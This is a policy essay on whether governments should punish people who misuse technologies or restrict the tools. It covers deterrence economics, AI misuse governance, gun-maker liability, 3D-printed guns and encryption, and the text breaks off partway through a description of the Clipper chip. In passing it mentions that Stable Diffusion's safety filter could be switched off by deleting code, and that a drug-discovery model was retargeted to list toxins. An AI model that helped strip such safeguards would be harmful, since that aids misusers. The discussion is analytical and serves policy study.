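# Punishing Misusers or Restricting Tools: One Argument in Firearms, Encryption, Credit Data and AI

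## The argument, its premises and how to test them

Rifles, encrypted messaging, credit databases and artificial intelligence (AI) models are useful technologies with mostly legitimate users, but a few people use them to harm others. A government that wants to reduce this harm can pursue the people who cause it, through prosecution or suits for damages. It can also restrict the tool itself by limiting who may have it or what it can do, or by prohibiting anyone from making or releasing it.

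When someone proposes restricting a tool, opponents often reply that the law should punish those who misuse it and leave the tool alone. Gun-rights campaigners use the slogan "Guns don't kill people, people kill people," and some people in AI policy make the same argument when they call for regulating use rather than development. Whether the argument is right for a given technology depends on a few facts about the misusers, the tool and the harm, and economists of law have spent decades working out which facts matter.

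Misuse has a narrow meaning in this debate. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, define it as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which excludes accidents and incompetent use. They acknowledge that people disagree about what counts as harmful, so they consider only cases that large parts of society would condemn. The same definition applies to other technologies. For AI, it also separates misuse from the danger that a system departs from its instructions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes the two by where the harmful objective comes from. In misuse, the user supplies it, and the system may follow instructions perfectly.

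### The argument in steps

Written out in full, the argument has five premises and a conclusion.

1. In every misuse some person chooses to do harm, and that person bears the blame.
2. Police and courts can find enough of these people, and punish them or make them pay, to keep misuse low.
3. A constraint on the tool cannot tell harmful users from legitimate ones, so it costs legitimate users a great deal.
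4. Misusers who lose one tool find another, so a constraint prevents little harm.
5. Governments should choose the measures that reduce harm at the lowest cost to legitimate use.

Conclusion: governments should punish misusers and leave the tool unconstrained.

The premise about blame is close to true by definition, since misuse is intentional. Many on both sides share the standard of lowest cost, though a believer in gun rights or privacy may hold that some uses deserve protection almost regardless of the consequences. The other three premises are factual claims that can be true of one technology and false of another. For example, all three are clearly true of kitchen knives and probably false of nerve agents.

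The conclusion also has two parts, that governments should punish misusers and that they should leave the tool unrestricted. Good policing supports the first but doesn't by itself support the second, because a government can both punish misusers and restrict the tool. To support the second, a defender of the argument has to show that the restriction would be too burdensome, or achieve too little, once police and courts have done what they can.

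### Moral, legal and economic forms

People who make the argument often shift between three versions of it. In the moral version, responsibility belongs to the person who chose to do harm, and it is unfair to take something from makers and owners who made no such choice. That is a strong point about who deserves punishment, but it settles less about prevention. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* models a user's effective capability as a function of the user's own ability, the AI's ability and the circumstances of use. Part of what a user can do therefore comes from the tool, even when the intention is entirely the user's. A misuser can deserve all of the blame for a harm they could not have caused without the tool.

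The legal version of the argument is that a maker should not be liable for a stranger's crime. This fits the ordinary structure of tort law, the law of civil wrongs. *Theories of the Common Law of Torts*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that victims claim a remedy from the person who wronged them. Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School gives a further reason in his encyclopedia entry *liability for accidents* (2008): a firm that had to pay for harms it did not cause might abandon production that society wants.

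Lawmakers make exceptions. Shavell lists vicarious liability, which lets a victim collect from someone who has some control over a wrongdoer too poor to pay. Anderljung and Hazell cite the US Fair Credit Billing Act, under which cardholders can challenge unauthorised charges above 50 dollars. Banks don't commit the fraud, but the rule gives them a reason to spend more on security. The legal version of the argument also covers only who pays damages, so a legislature could shield a manufacturer from every lawsuit over strangers' crimes and still require it to hold a licence.

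In the economic version, punishment deters misuse while burdening legitimate users less than a constraint would, because only wrongdoers are punished. Evidence can confirm or refute this version, unlike the moral and legal ones.

### When punishment deters

The theory goes back to Jeremy Bentham in 1789 and, after a long gap, to an article by the economist Gary Becker in 1968. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, survey what followed. A person weighing a harmful act expects a gain, g, and faces a sanction of size s with probability p. If the person is neutral about risk, the threat deters when

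p × s > g.

Suppose a fraudster expects to make 2,000 dollars and faces a fine of 10,000. With a 10% chance of conviction, the expected fine is 1,000 dollars and the fraudster goes ahead. With a 30% chance, it is 3,000 dollars and the fraudster stops. By the same reasoning, a court should set the fine at the harm divided by the probability of detection. The legal reference site FindLaw gives the example of a 1,000-dollar harm with a 25% detection rate, which calls for a fine of 4,000 dollars. At a detection rate of 1%, the same harm would require a fine of 100,000 dollars.

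Becker noticed that a state can save money by hiring fewer police and imposing larger fines, since a larger penalty can offset a lower chance of being caught. If this always worked, the difficulty of tracing people who misuse encryption or AI would matter little, because courts could punish those who were caught more severely. But raising a fine beyond what the offender owns adds no deterrence. Prison terms also have a limit, which Polinsky and Shavell consider particularly important. The first years may hurt most, and offenders tend to discount the distant future, so doubling a sentence may produce much less than double the deterrence.

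Research on actual offenders supports the same conclusion. NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary by the US Justice Department's research arm, concludes that the certainty of being caught deters far more than the punishment does. It draws on the criminologist Daniel Nagin, so it adds no independent evidence to his own review, *Deterrence*, which specifies that the chance of apprehension is what deters and that the severity of what follows matters less. Tyler (2025), a social psychologist, agrees in *Perceptual Deterrence* that perceived certainty matters most, but calls deterrence a costly way to achieve small gains in compliance. Longer sentences are therefore a poor substitute for finding people who misuse a technology that hides its users.

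Court errors also weaken the threat of punishment. Let a be the chance that a court wrongly acquits a guilty person whom police have detected, and c the chance that it wrongly convicts an innocent one. Polinsky and Shavell's analysis implies that the threat deters only when p × s × (1 − a − c) > g, because wrongful acquittals lower the expected penalty for misuse and wrongful convictions raise it for innocent people. With FindLaw's figures, a 20% rate of wrongful acquittal and a 10% rate of wrongful conviction cut the deterrent value of the expected fine from 1,000 dollars to 700. Both errors become more likely when criminals use stolen accounts.

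### Liability after harm or regulation before it

Punishing a misuser happens after the act or the harm, while constraining a tool happens before. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, named four conditions that determine which approach to use. The table shows which approach each condition favors, according to his later work.

| Condition | Favours liability after harm | Favours regulation beforehand |
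|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | Private parties know more than the state | The state knows more than private parties |
| Ability to pay | The wrongdoer can pay for the whole harm | The harm exceeds the wrongdoer's assets |
| Chance of a suit | Victims can identify the wrongdoer | The wrongdoer will probably escape |
| Administrative cost | Harm is rare, so there are few cases to handle | A cheap check or barrier prevents the harm |

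Economists call someone "judgment-proof" if they cannot pay in full for the harm they cause. Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) gives the example of an injurer with assets of 30,000 dollars who faces liability of 100,000. The injurer treats this like a liability of 30,000, the most they can lose, and so takes too little care and too many risks. Many criminals are in this position, which is one reason states imprison them as well as suing or fining them.

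In *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (2003), Shavell extended the comparison to crime. A state that cannot easily catch people who pollute a reservoir should fence it. Another of his examples favours the argument for punishing misusers. If the state cannot tell which gun carriers will threaten someone, it may do best to let people carry guns and punish those who brandish them. Prevention can also be far too expensive, as it would be to put a police officer in every car to stop bad driving.

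A middle course is to punish a dangerous act whether or not it does harm. Shavell imagines an act that is worth 50 to the person who commits it and has a one-in-ten chance of causing a harm of 1,000. If the sanction applies only when harm occurs, it has to reach 500 to deter, so it works only on people who have that much. If the act is always punished, a sanction of 50 is enough. Laws against attempted crimes follow this logic, and they can deter misusers too poor for the threat of damages to stop.

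Shavell developed his 1984 conditions for accidents, where the state regulates the same party that creates the risk. A constraint aimed at misuse also burdens the tool's makers and all its other users, most of whom create no risk. This added burden is a fair reason to require a stronger justification for constraining a dual-use tool than for a fire code, but it does not force a choice between liability and regulation. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell found that liability alone is best when injurers always face suit and can always pay. When their incentives are somewhat weaker, combining liability with a regulatory standard is best, and the standard can be looser than if it were used alone. When suits are very unlikely or injurers' assets are very small, liability adds nothing to the standard.

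### The Misuse Chain

For AI, Anderljung and Hazell replace the division into before and after with a sequence they call the Misuse Chain, in which someone acquires the capabilities to do harm, misuses them and causes harm, and then others respond. In spear phishing, which means sending fraudulent messages tailored to one victim, the attacker needs a language model and personal details about the target. Providers can act on the model, mail services can screen the messages, and prosecutors can go after the sender. Responses include rule changes as well as punishment. After a Harvard student used an early language model in 2019 to send 1,001 comments to an Idaho consultation on its Medicaid programme, the US government's comment portal added tests to keep out automated submissions.

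Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer to act late in the chain, which puts them closer to the argument for punishing misusers than their paper's title might suggest. A provider asked how to break into a network cannot tell whether the question comes from a thief or a security consultant, whereas a prosecutor looking at a finished crime knows what the person did with the answer. Anderljung and Hazell favour restricting capabilities when the harm is large, when action later in the chain does too little, or when access can be restricted without much harm to legitimate users. They use nuclear weapons to illustrate the second condition. Defence against a warhead is difficult and retaliation risks escalation, so states try to limit who gets one.

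A government can restrict capabilities other than the AI itself. In 2021 two researchers changed a drug-discovery model to reward toxicity instead of penalizing it, and within hours a 2015 laptop had listed more than 40,000 toxins. They had built the model with public data and software, so a rule about the model would have been hard to enforce. But anyone who wants to make one of those substances still needs ingredients and often a supplier. The journal version of the paper, by Anderljung, Hazell and von Knebel (2025), keeps the original's chain and adds the example of screening DNA orders, which Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (2026) also recommends. Society can also adapt in broader ways. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) compare AI with road traffic, where collisions with pedestrians rose and later fell.

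Some constraints exist to make punishment work. A provider that logs outputs or hides a detectable watermark in them barely restricts honest users but makes misusers easier to trace, which raises p in the deterrence formula. People who want to rely on punishment therefore have a reason to support such constraints, unless they object to the loss of privacy.

### Weighing a constraint

Nearly every constraint also blocks some good uses, which Anderljung and Hazell call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They propose to judge it by a product:

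Value Ratio × Targetedness Ratio.

The Value Ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total value of legitimate use. Targetedness is the proportional reduction in harm from a constraint divided by the proportional reduction in value. It is the product of two ratios. The first is the share of misuses caught over the share of legitimate uses caught by mistake, and the second is the average effect on a caught misuse over the average effect on a caught legitimate use. The prose of the 2023 paper inverts this ratio, but its equation puts misuse on top, which fits its remark that a high ratio is desirable. The Value Ratio times Targetedness equals the harm avoided divided by the value lost. If the result is above 1, the constraint does more good than harm.

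Suppose people use a tool legitimately a million times a year, at a value of 10 dollars each time, and misuse it 1,000 times, at a cost of 5,000 dollars each. The harm is 5 million dollars and the value is 10 million, so the Value Ratio is 0.5. A filter then blocks 60% of misuses and 1% of legitimate uses. Blocking a misuse prevents only half its harm on average, perhaps because half of the blocked misusers cause the same harm by other means, while blocking a legitimate use loses its full value. Targetedness is (60% / 1%) × 0.5, or 30, and multiplying it by the Value Ratio gives 15. The filter prevents 1.5 million dollars of harm and costs legitimate users 100,000 dollars.

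A total ban catches every misuse and every use, so its ratio of catches is 1. If it also halves the harm, the product is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. The ban then prevents 2.5 million dollars of harm and destroys 10 million of value. It prevents more harm than the filter but fails the test. It would break even only if each misuse cost 20,000 dollars instead of 5,000.

Police and courts that deter misuse reduce the harm left for the filter to prevent, which lowers the Value Ratio. With the same numbers, if they removed 90% of the harm, the filter's product would fall to 1.5, and it would still be worth having until they removed more than about 93%. Whether a constraint is worth having therefore depends on its precision as well as on policing. A precise one can be justified even when policing is very good, and a blunt one may not be justified even when there is none.

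The formula's result depends on how accurate its inputs are, and no one can count misuses that have not happened yet. Anderljung and Hazell want both sides of the ratio to include effects on third parties, which are easy to miss. One harm of a constraint is that researchers who lose access to a model can no longer examine it for faults. As a benefit of preventing misuse, they cite an estimate by researchers at Microsoft and Google that without investment in spam filtering people would see 300 times as much spam, which would make e-mail less useful to everybody.

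### Where someone can intervene in AI

AI offers more places to intervene than a gun or a credit file does, because a model passes through several hands before it reaches a user. The report's AI cases concern general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, most of them legitimate. Developers need chips and cloud computing to train and run a model, and the sellers of both can check their customers. Developers also decide who gets the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Whoever has the weights can run and change the model. Some developers keep them and offer a hosted model, which users reach only through the provider's service. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists the safeguards available for hosted models: training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring for attempts to obtain dangerous help, and vetted access, which limits risky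 capabilities to approved users and purposes. Other developers publish the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. Safeguards on such an open-weight model work only if the person running it leaves them in place. Users of early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, for example, could switch off its safety filter by deleting a few lines of code. The remaining places to intervene are the companies that build applications on the model, the platforms that distribute those applications or their output, and the user. The argument for punishing misusers would target only the user.

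### Six questions for every case

The premises, Shavell's conditions and the targetedness formula reduce to six questions that apply to any technology, three about punishment and three about constraint.

1. Can police or victims find the misuser? The evidence on deterrence makes this the most important question about punishment, and a tool that hides its users changes the answer.
2. Can the law deter the misuser, or make them pay? A fine means little to someone without assets, and prison means little to someone who expects to die in the attack or lives beyond the reach of the courts.
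3. Can anyone repair the harm afterwards? A bank can refund a stolen sum. No sentence brings back a dead victim, and even a perfect record of convictions leaves such losses where they fell.
4. Can the constraint tell misuse from use? The filter and the ban in the example differ almost entirely on this point.
5. Can misusers get a substitute? What counts is marginal risk, the harm a tool adds beyond what misusers could already do without it. If an equally good tool is a download away, the constraint burdens honest users and prevents little.
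6. Does the constraint weaken defenders? An AI system that finds flaws in software helps a burglar break in and helps the owner patch the hole, and Anderljung and Hazell expect the same of models that write phishing messages and can also learn to spot them. If a constraint binds defenders while attackers evade it, harm can go up.

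## Firearms: suing makers, sentencing users and limiting guns

"Guns don't kill people, people kill people" is a claim about causes as well as blame. People who use the slogan usually mean that someone determined to kill will find a way, so with a law against guns, killers would use other weapons and about as many people would die. The strongest version adds that most owners obey the law and that criminals get guns anyway.

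Braga and Cook (2018), in *The Association of Firearm Caliber With Likelihood of Death From Gunshot Injury*, examined police files on shootings in Boston from 2010 to 2014. Gangs figured in two-thirds of the cases where detectives knew the motive, and the victims had on average about twelve previous court arraignments. Most of the violence took place within a small circle that the police already knew. Federal law forbids people with felony convictions to have guns, but prosecutors still charge many of them with having one.

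Criminals' access to guns can change, though. *Focused deterrence strategies effects on crime* (Braga, Weisburd and Turchan, 2019) cites fieldwork in Chicago, where gangs that expected a police response to gun violence kept guns away from their younger and more impulsive members.

### A shield for gun makers

In the late 1990s, several American cities sued gun makers over the cost of shootings. Congress responded in 2005 with the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which put the legal version of the argument into federal law. Its findings, in the United States Code's *Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms* (2022), begin with the constitutional right to keep and bear arms, and then state that companies that lawfully make and sell guns should not be liable when criminals misuse products that work as intended.

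The Act bars "qualified civil liability actions" in federal and state courts. These are suits against gun makers and sellers for harm that results from a criminal's misuse of a gun. The Act also required courts to immediately dismiss any such suit pending on the day it became law.

The exceptions in the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act mostly concern wrongs by the company itself. A victim can sue a seller who negligently supplies a gun to someone likely to misuse it, or a company that causes the harm by knowingly breaking a law on selling or marketing guns. Buyers can sue for breach of contract or warranty. People can also sue over defects in design or manufacture, but if someone fired the gun in a deliberate criminal act, courts must treat that act as the sole cause of the injury. The owner of a pistol that goes off when dropped can therefore sue the maker, but a murder victim's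 family cannot argue that a safer design would have stopped the killer.

The Act leaves background checks, licensing and bans in place. It takes away one reason for makers to watch which dealers they supply, and a source of compensation that matters to victims because few shooters can pay damages. Its supporters reply that enough lawsuits could ruin a lawful business even if it won them all. Proposals to shield AI developers from liability for their users' crimes have a similar structure.

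The Supreme Court ruled on the exception for knowing violations in June 2025, in *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*. Mexico had sued seven American gun makers and a distributor, arguing that they had aided and abetted dealers who illegally sold guns to traffickers supplying the drug cartels, and that aiding an illegal sale is itself a knowing violation. An appeals court let the suit go ahead, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed.

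Justice Kagan's opinion depended on what it means to aid a crime. As the law firm Weil (2025) summarises it, the helper must take a "conscious" and "culpable" part in someone else's wrongdoing. A maker has to take steps to promote the crime. Knowing that some customers will misuse its goods is not enough, and neither is doing ordinary business that occasionally assists a crime. The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) quotes her conclusion that a manufacturer is not an accomplice to every independent retailer "whom it fails to make follow the law."

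Two concurring opinions have different implications for future suits. Justice Jackson, quoted in Howe's *Justices reject Mexico's suit against gun manufacturers* (2025), objected that Mexico had not identified the dealers who broke the law and was complaining about practices that "legislatures and voters have declined to prohibit." On that reasoning, a legislature could prohibit them. Because the exception covers state as well as federal statutes, a state that regulates gun marketing more strictly also exposes makers to more suits. According to ACRU's *Supreme Court Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Attempt to Blame American Gun Manufacturers* (2025), Justice Thomas suggested that a plaintiff may need an earlier finding of guilt or liability before using the exception. If so, victims would have to wait for someone else to win a case first.

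After the ruling, Smith & Wesson's lawyer, Noel Francisco, told the press that the company was not responsible for "criminals misusing that product to hurt people," the ABA Journal reported. The ruling settled who pays damages. Whether the product makes the crimes deadlier is a separate question, which researchers have been able to test.

### Whether the weapon matters

In 1972 the legal scholar Franklin Zimring compared fatal and non-fatal shootings and found the circumstances, the attackers and the victims very similar. Many survivors had been lucky about the path of the bullet. But victims of larger-calibre guns, which fire wider bullets, died more often. Zimring called this effect of the weapon, independent of the attacker's determination, "instrumentality". Sceptics answered that calibre reflects intent, because a person who badly wants to kill will choose a bigger gun.

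Braga and Cook repeated the analysis with better data. They took all 221 Boston killings from those five years and a random sample of 300 of the 1,012 people who survived a criminal shooting. A few exclusions left 511 cases, and police had established the calibre in 367 of them. They grouped the guns by calibre as small (.22 to .32), medium (.38, .380 and 9 mm) or large (.357 magnum and up).

Braga and Cook then tested the sceptics' reply that determined killers choose bigger guns. If that were so, larger calibres should go along with other signs of determination, such as more shots and wounds, or a bullet in the head rather than the leg. They found no statistically significant link between calibre and any of these signs, or between calibre and the motive, the place or the victim's background. They therefore treated calibre as if it had been assigned at random.

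Shootings with larger-calibre guns were more likely to be fatal. The odds of death (the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving) were 2.3 times as high with a medium-calibre gun as with a small-calibre one, and 4.5 times as high with a large-calibre one. Using these results, Braga and Cook simulated the same shootings with only small-calibre guns and estimated that there would have been 39.5% fewer gun homicides.

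That estimate is probably a little high. The paper's unadjusted counts give odds of about 1.5 and 3 times, compared with the adjusted 2.3 and 4.5. Scaling those counts up to all the shootings in the police files gives a reduction of about 35%. Police also failed to establish the calibre for 37% of survivors but only 17% of the dead. The authors found no pattern in the gaps but admit that this does not settle the matter. A study of this size can also miss a moderate link between calibre and intent. Head and neck wounds were somewhat more common with large-calibre guns, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

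Intent clearly matters as well. Police recovered evidence of six shots on average in the fatal cases and four in the others, and 65% of the dead had more than one wound, compared with 27% of the survivors. The study therefore refutes only the strong form of the slogan, which holds that the weapon makes no difference. But a gap of a third or more in deaths, from calibre alone, is hard to explain by small differences in intent that the data might have missed.

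The simulation also assumes that every shooting would have gone ahead with a smaller gun, so it does not estimate what any law would do. A law might stop some attacks altogether, or attackers might find a larger gun despite it. Braga and Cook say their result cannot show that a particular regulation is worth its cost. They cite a 2018 survey in which the RAND Corporation, a research institute, asked gun policy experts what share of the gun homicides prevented by a policy would happen by other means instead. The typical expert who favoured permissive laws said 90%, and the typical expert who favoured restrictive laws said 20%.

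That disagreement makes an eightfold difference in the targetedness formula. If a law stops 100 gun homicides, one group expects it to save 10 lives and the other expects 80. Braga and Cook's evidence favours the restrictive side, since even a switch from a large gun to a small one saves lives, and they think it plausible that a switch to knives or clubs would save more. But their evidence covers only what happens once an attack begins, not how many people would switch.

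### Longer sentences in Richmond

Advocates of punishing misusers could point to a famous success in Richmond, Virginia, which had one of the highest murder rates in the United States in the mid-1990s. In February 1997 the federal prosecutor's office there announced Project Exile, a plan to prosecute in federal court every felon caught with a gun, along with gun cases that involved drugs or domestic violence. According to Raphael and Ludwig (2003), in *Prison Sentence Enhancements*, a felon convicted of having a gun now faced five years with no early release, probably in a prison outside the state, and had less chance of bail. City buses carried the message that "an illegal gun will get you five years in federal prison."

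Between 1997 and 1998 Richmond's gun homicide rate fell by nearly 40%, from 62 to 39 per 100,000 residents. The National Rifle Association and Handgun Control, its chief opponent, both praised the programme, and the Bush administration proposed $550 million over two years for a national effort based partly on it.

Raphael and Ludwig found that Richmond's murder rate would almost certainly have fallen without Project Exile. The year 1997 was a bad starting point because homicides had risen by 40% since 1996, and comparing those two years would make Exile appear to have increased murders. Federal gun convictions did not increase until 1998, when they more than tripled. When Raphael and Ludwig left out 1997 and compared the averages for 1995–96 and 1998–99, the fall was 31%. Over the same period, gun homicides fell by 20% to 35% in four groups of comparison cities.

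Richmond's fall was still unusually large in absolute terms, at 15.6 per 100,000, but so was its earlier rise. American cities where murder had risen most in the decade to the mid-1990s saw the largest falls afterwards, perhaps because the violence around crack cocaine had subsided. Based on that pattern, Richmond's rise of about 22 per 100,000 predicted a fall of 13.3, and the remaining 2.3 was well within the ordinary variation between cities.

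Two further checks supported the same conclusion. Very few juveniles have felony convictions, so Exile should have reduced killings by adults more than killings by juveniles. But adult homicide arrests rose relative to juvenile ones in Richmond, while this ratio fell elsewhere. Across cities from 1994 to 1999, increases in federal gun convictions were not associated with declines in gun homicide.

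The economist Steven Levitt, who commented on the chapter, reran the data and found the results robust, but he objected that the programme's likely effect was too small to detect. Exile added about 80 convictions a year, which he reckoned raised the total punishment in Richmond by 10%. From earlier research he expected this to cut crime by about 2.5%, or two or three homicides a year, which is within the normal variation for a violent city. Raphael and Ludwig agree that they can rule out the dramatic success that Exile's supporters claimed, but not a modest one.

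A modest success might still have cost more than it was worth. Cook and Ludwig calculated that a reduction of 15% to 20% would be worth 150 to 240 million dollars, compared with a cost of 40 million over the first two years. If the value scales in proportion, Levitt's 2.5% is worth around 30 million.

Rosenfeld, Fornango and Baumer (2005) reached a more favourable verdict. They compared Richmond with 95 large cities from 1992 to 2001 and found that its gun homicides fell by 22% a year under Exile, against about 10% elsewhere. Based on this study, the profile *Project Exile* on CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that evaluates crime programmes, rates Exile "Promising". The site reviewed Raphael and Ludwig's chapter but left it out of the rating. The 2005 study controlled for poverty, police numbers and cocaine use, but the profile lists no control for how far murder had risen in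 each city beforehand, the factor that explained most of Richmond's fall in Raphael and Ludwig's analysis. The evidence for Exile is therefore mixed and does not support the claim of a 40% reduction.

Exile mostly lengthened sentences and did less to raise the chance of arrest, so, based on research on deterrence, we would expect a weak result. The programme is the most popular example of punishing misusers, but it is an awkward one because it relied on a limit on who may own a gun. It punished felons for possessing a gun, whether or not they had shot anyone.

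### Surer punishment for fewer people

In Boston's Operation Ceasefire in the 1990s, police, social workers and members of the community met gang members face to face. They warned that if anyone in a gang fired a gun, the authorities would use every legal means against the whole gang, and offered help with jobs, housing and drug treatment to those who wanted to leave. Criminologists call this method focused deterrence. It raises the perceived chance of punishment for a few hundred people the police can name, and it gives each gang a reason to restrain its own members.

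Braga and colleagues combined 24 evaluations of such programmes, all but one of them American. In 19, at least one kind of crime fell significantly. The table gives the programmes' average effects in standard deviations. Researchers conventionally call an effect of 0.5 medium.

| Evaluations | Average effect on crime |
|---|---|
| All 24 | 0.38 |
| Programmes aimed at gangs and similar groups | 0.66 |
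| Programmes aimed at high-risk individuals | 0.20 |
| Programmes aimed at street drug markets | 0.09 |
| Studies with poorly matched comparison groups | 0.70 |
| Studies with well-matched comparison groups | 0.19 |
| All, after a correction for unpublished studies | 0.22 |

More rigorous studies found smaller effects. In Boston, for example, the evaluation of the original Ceasefire reported a 63% fall in youth homicides compared with other cities' trends, while a stricter study of the revived programme in the 2000s, which matched gangs with similar gangs, found 31% fewer shootings. Gains can also fade. In Kansas City, homicides were 40% lower after one month and 29% lower after six, but after a year the researchers could no longer detect a difference. Braga himself led several of the evaluations in the review, including both Boston ones, and none of the 24 assigned the programme at random.

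The last of these objections now has an answer. *Focused deterrence can reduce crime* (Braga, Turchan and Weisburd, 2026) covers 50 evaluations, nine of them randomised trials. Crime fell by 23% overall compared with control groups, and by 16% in the randomised trials, which is good evidence that focused deterrence works.

The result cannot be credited to punishment alone, because the programmes combine threats with services and moral appeals from neighbours and clergy, and the evaluations cannot separate their effects. The programmes also depend on police knowing who the likely shooters are. Gangs that fight over territory are easy to identify, and the effect is largest there. Police would not know to invite a lone attacker with no record to the meeting.

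### Limits on who may have a gun

American gun laws more often limit who may have a gun than ban guns outright. Under a permit-to-purchase law, for example, a buyer must pass a check and get a licence before the sale. Such a law can distinguish between buyers to some degree, because it stops those with a violent record, while others pay a fee and lose some time. How many lives it saves depends largely on how many of the people it turns away get a gun another way, and RAND's experts disagreed widely on a similar question.

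California also lets judges issue gun violence restraining orders, which take guns away from individuals who pose a significant danger. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs new bills to further prevent gun violence* (2026), courts issued such orders against 1,727 people in 2024. The governor's office also says that the orders served to prevent 58 threatened mass shootings in their first three years, though nobody can know how many of the 58 people would have gone through with it. For lawful owners, this is about as precise as a constraint can be, since it affects only people whom a court has judged dangerous. Like focused deterrence, though, it works only if somebody notices the danger first.

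Point-of-sale laws also depend on people having to buy their guns. Someone with a 3D printer and a design file can make one at home, with no background check and no serial number for police to trace. Fortune (2026) reports that police believe the man who killed the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare in 2024 probably used a printed gun. Home printing therefore weakens both limits on buyers and investigations of shooters.

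### Printers that refuse to print guns

According to News From The States, Colorado, Maine, New Jersey, New York, Virginia and Washington tightened their rules on 3D-printed or untraceable guns in 2026, in some cases by restricting the sharing of design files. New York and California went further by setting requirements for the printers themselves, which people also use to make toys, spare parts and prototypes.

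New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the first such law on 27 May 2026 as part of the state budget. The law sets up a panel of experts to write a standard for software that compares each design with a library of gun parts and blocks the printing of anything too similar. Fortune reports that the requirement will not begin before 2029 and can start later if the panel decides the technology is not ready.

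California's bill, AB 2047, passed the state Senate by 30 votes to 10 and the Assembly by 60 to 18, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 26 September. The legislature had already softened the bill. According to Stevenson (2026), in *California AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Passes Legislature, Awaits Governor's Decision* on the trade site Fabbaloo, the amended version avoids the technical problems by starting with a waiting period that ends on 1 July 2027. Udinmwen (2026), in *California's new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology*, reports that the main duty on manufacturers exempts existing printers and cannot take effect until ASTM, a body that sets technical standards, has acted. As of October 2026, neither state required printers to block anything.

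Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the California bill, argues that printed guns have no serial number or paper trail and that the law stops them "at the source". Her point about tracing is the stronger one, because even a policy of punishing misusers depends on police being able to find them.

The main objection is that software cannot reliably recognise a gun part. Stevenson points out that many gun parts have the same shape as ordinary parts, and that a model of a hand drill looks rather like a weapon. A filter that blocks drills annoys the people who make them, but gun designers can imitate a drill's shape to get past a filter that allows them.

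Suppose Californians print ten million objects a year, including a thousand gun parts. A filter that blocks 90% of the gun parts and wrongly blocks one in a thousand other objects would stop 900 gun parts and about 10,000 other objects. If each mistake costs its victim 10 dollars, the mistakes cost about 100,000 dollars a year. Leaving aside the cost of building and running it, the filter would be worth having if the gun parts it blocked would otherwise have done more than about 110 dollars of harm each, on average.

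So the mistakes matter less than whether the filter would prevent many guns from being made. Since existing printers are exempt, someone who wants to make a gun can use an old printer. They can also alter the design until the software accepts it, and only one person needs to do this and share the file. The filter would then mainly stop careless or casual makers, such as a teenager who downloads a well-known design. Supporters can reasonably say that careless people commit crimes too, but the 90% in the example would be far too high for anyone who tried to get round the filter.

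American courts may also have to decide whether a state can block a gun design. *VanDerStok*, a Supreme Court case about kits for assembling guns at home, dealt with physical parts, but New York's law also covers instructions. The Syracuse Law Review's *"Blueprint Blocking" is New York's New Battleground Against Ghost Guns* notes that *VanDerStok* left open whether a blueprint's code is closer to protected speech or to a gun component.

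## Encryption: access for police and security for everyone

Police investigating a shooting usually have a victim, a scene and sometimes a bullet, but encryption can keep them from learning that a crime took place at all. In this debate, police and prosecutors, whose job is to punish misusers, want to restrict the tool itself. They say they cannot otherwise find or convict the misusers.

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. Many services keep a key themselves, so they can read users' messages and give them to police. With end-to-end encryption, which WhatsApp and Signal use, the users' devices create the keys and the company never has them. The company cannot read the messages it delivers, though it may still know who wrote to whom and when. Anyone who unlocks a phone can still read what is on it.

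### The police case

The argument for police access starts from search warrants. A judge can let police search a suspect's home, parcels or car, and a British government spokesperson said that "the online world is no different" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). But if only the suspect's phone holds the key, the provider has nothing readable to hand over, even under a warrant.

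It is hard to say how often encryption keeps police out of phones they have legal authority to search. In 2018 the FBI's director, Christopher Wray, said that agents had failed to open nearly 7,800 such phones in a year. The Washington Post then reported that the FBI had counted many phones more than once, and that the true number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000. Neither figure measures how many cases failed because agents could not open a phone.

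Child-abuse material gives the police a stronger case. Companies that can see the pictures on their services compare them with digital fingerprints of known abuse images and report the matches. In the United States these reports go to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which received 36.2 million in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024, a fall partly due to a change in how companies group duplicate reports. Young children rarely go to the police, and two offenders who swap pictures will not report each other, so a company's report is often the first sign of the crime. Where the company cannot see the pictures, it makes no report, the police have no suspect to name in a warrant, and the chance of punishment falls towards zero.

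### The Clipper chip

The first American attempt to keep both strong encryption and wiretaps was the Clipper chip, which the Clinton administration announced in April 1993. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, designed it for telephones. Matt Blaze, a computer scientist then at AT&T Bell Laboratories, describes how it worked in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*.

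1. Each chip had its own permanent "unit key". The government kept a copy "in escrow", split between two agencies so that neither could use it alone.
2. Two phones agreed on a fresh session key for each call and encrypted the call with it.
3. Before the chips would talk, each sent a Law Enforcement Access Field. This was a block of 128 bits that held the session key, encrypted with the unit key, along with the chip's serial number and a 16-bit checksum.
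4. The receiving chip tested the checksum and refused to decrypt the call if it was wrong.
5. Police with a warrant could read the serial number, obtain both halves of the unit key from the agencies, recover the session key and listen.

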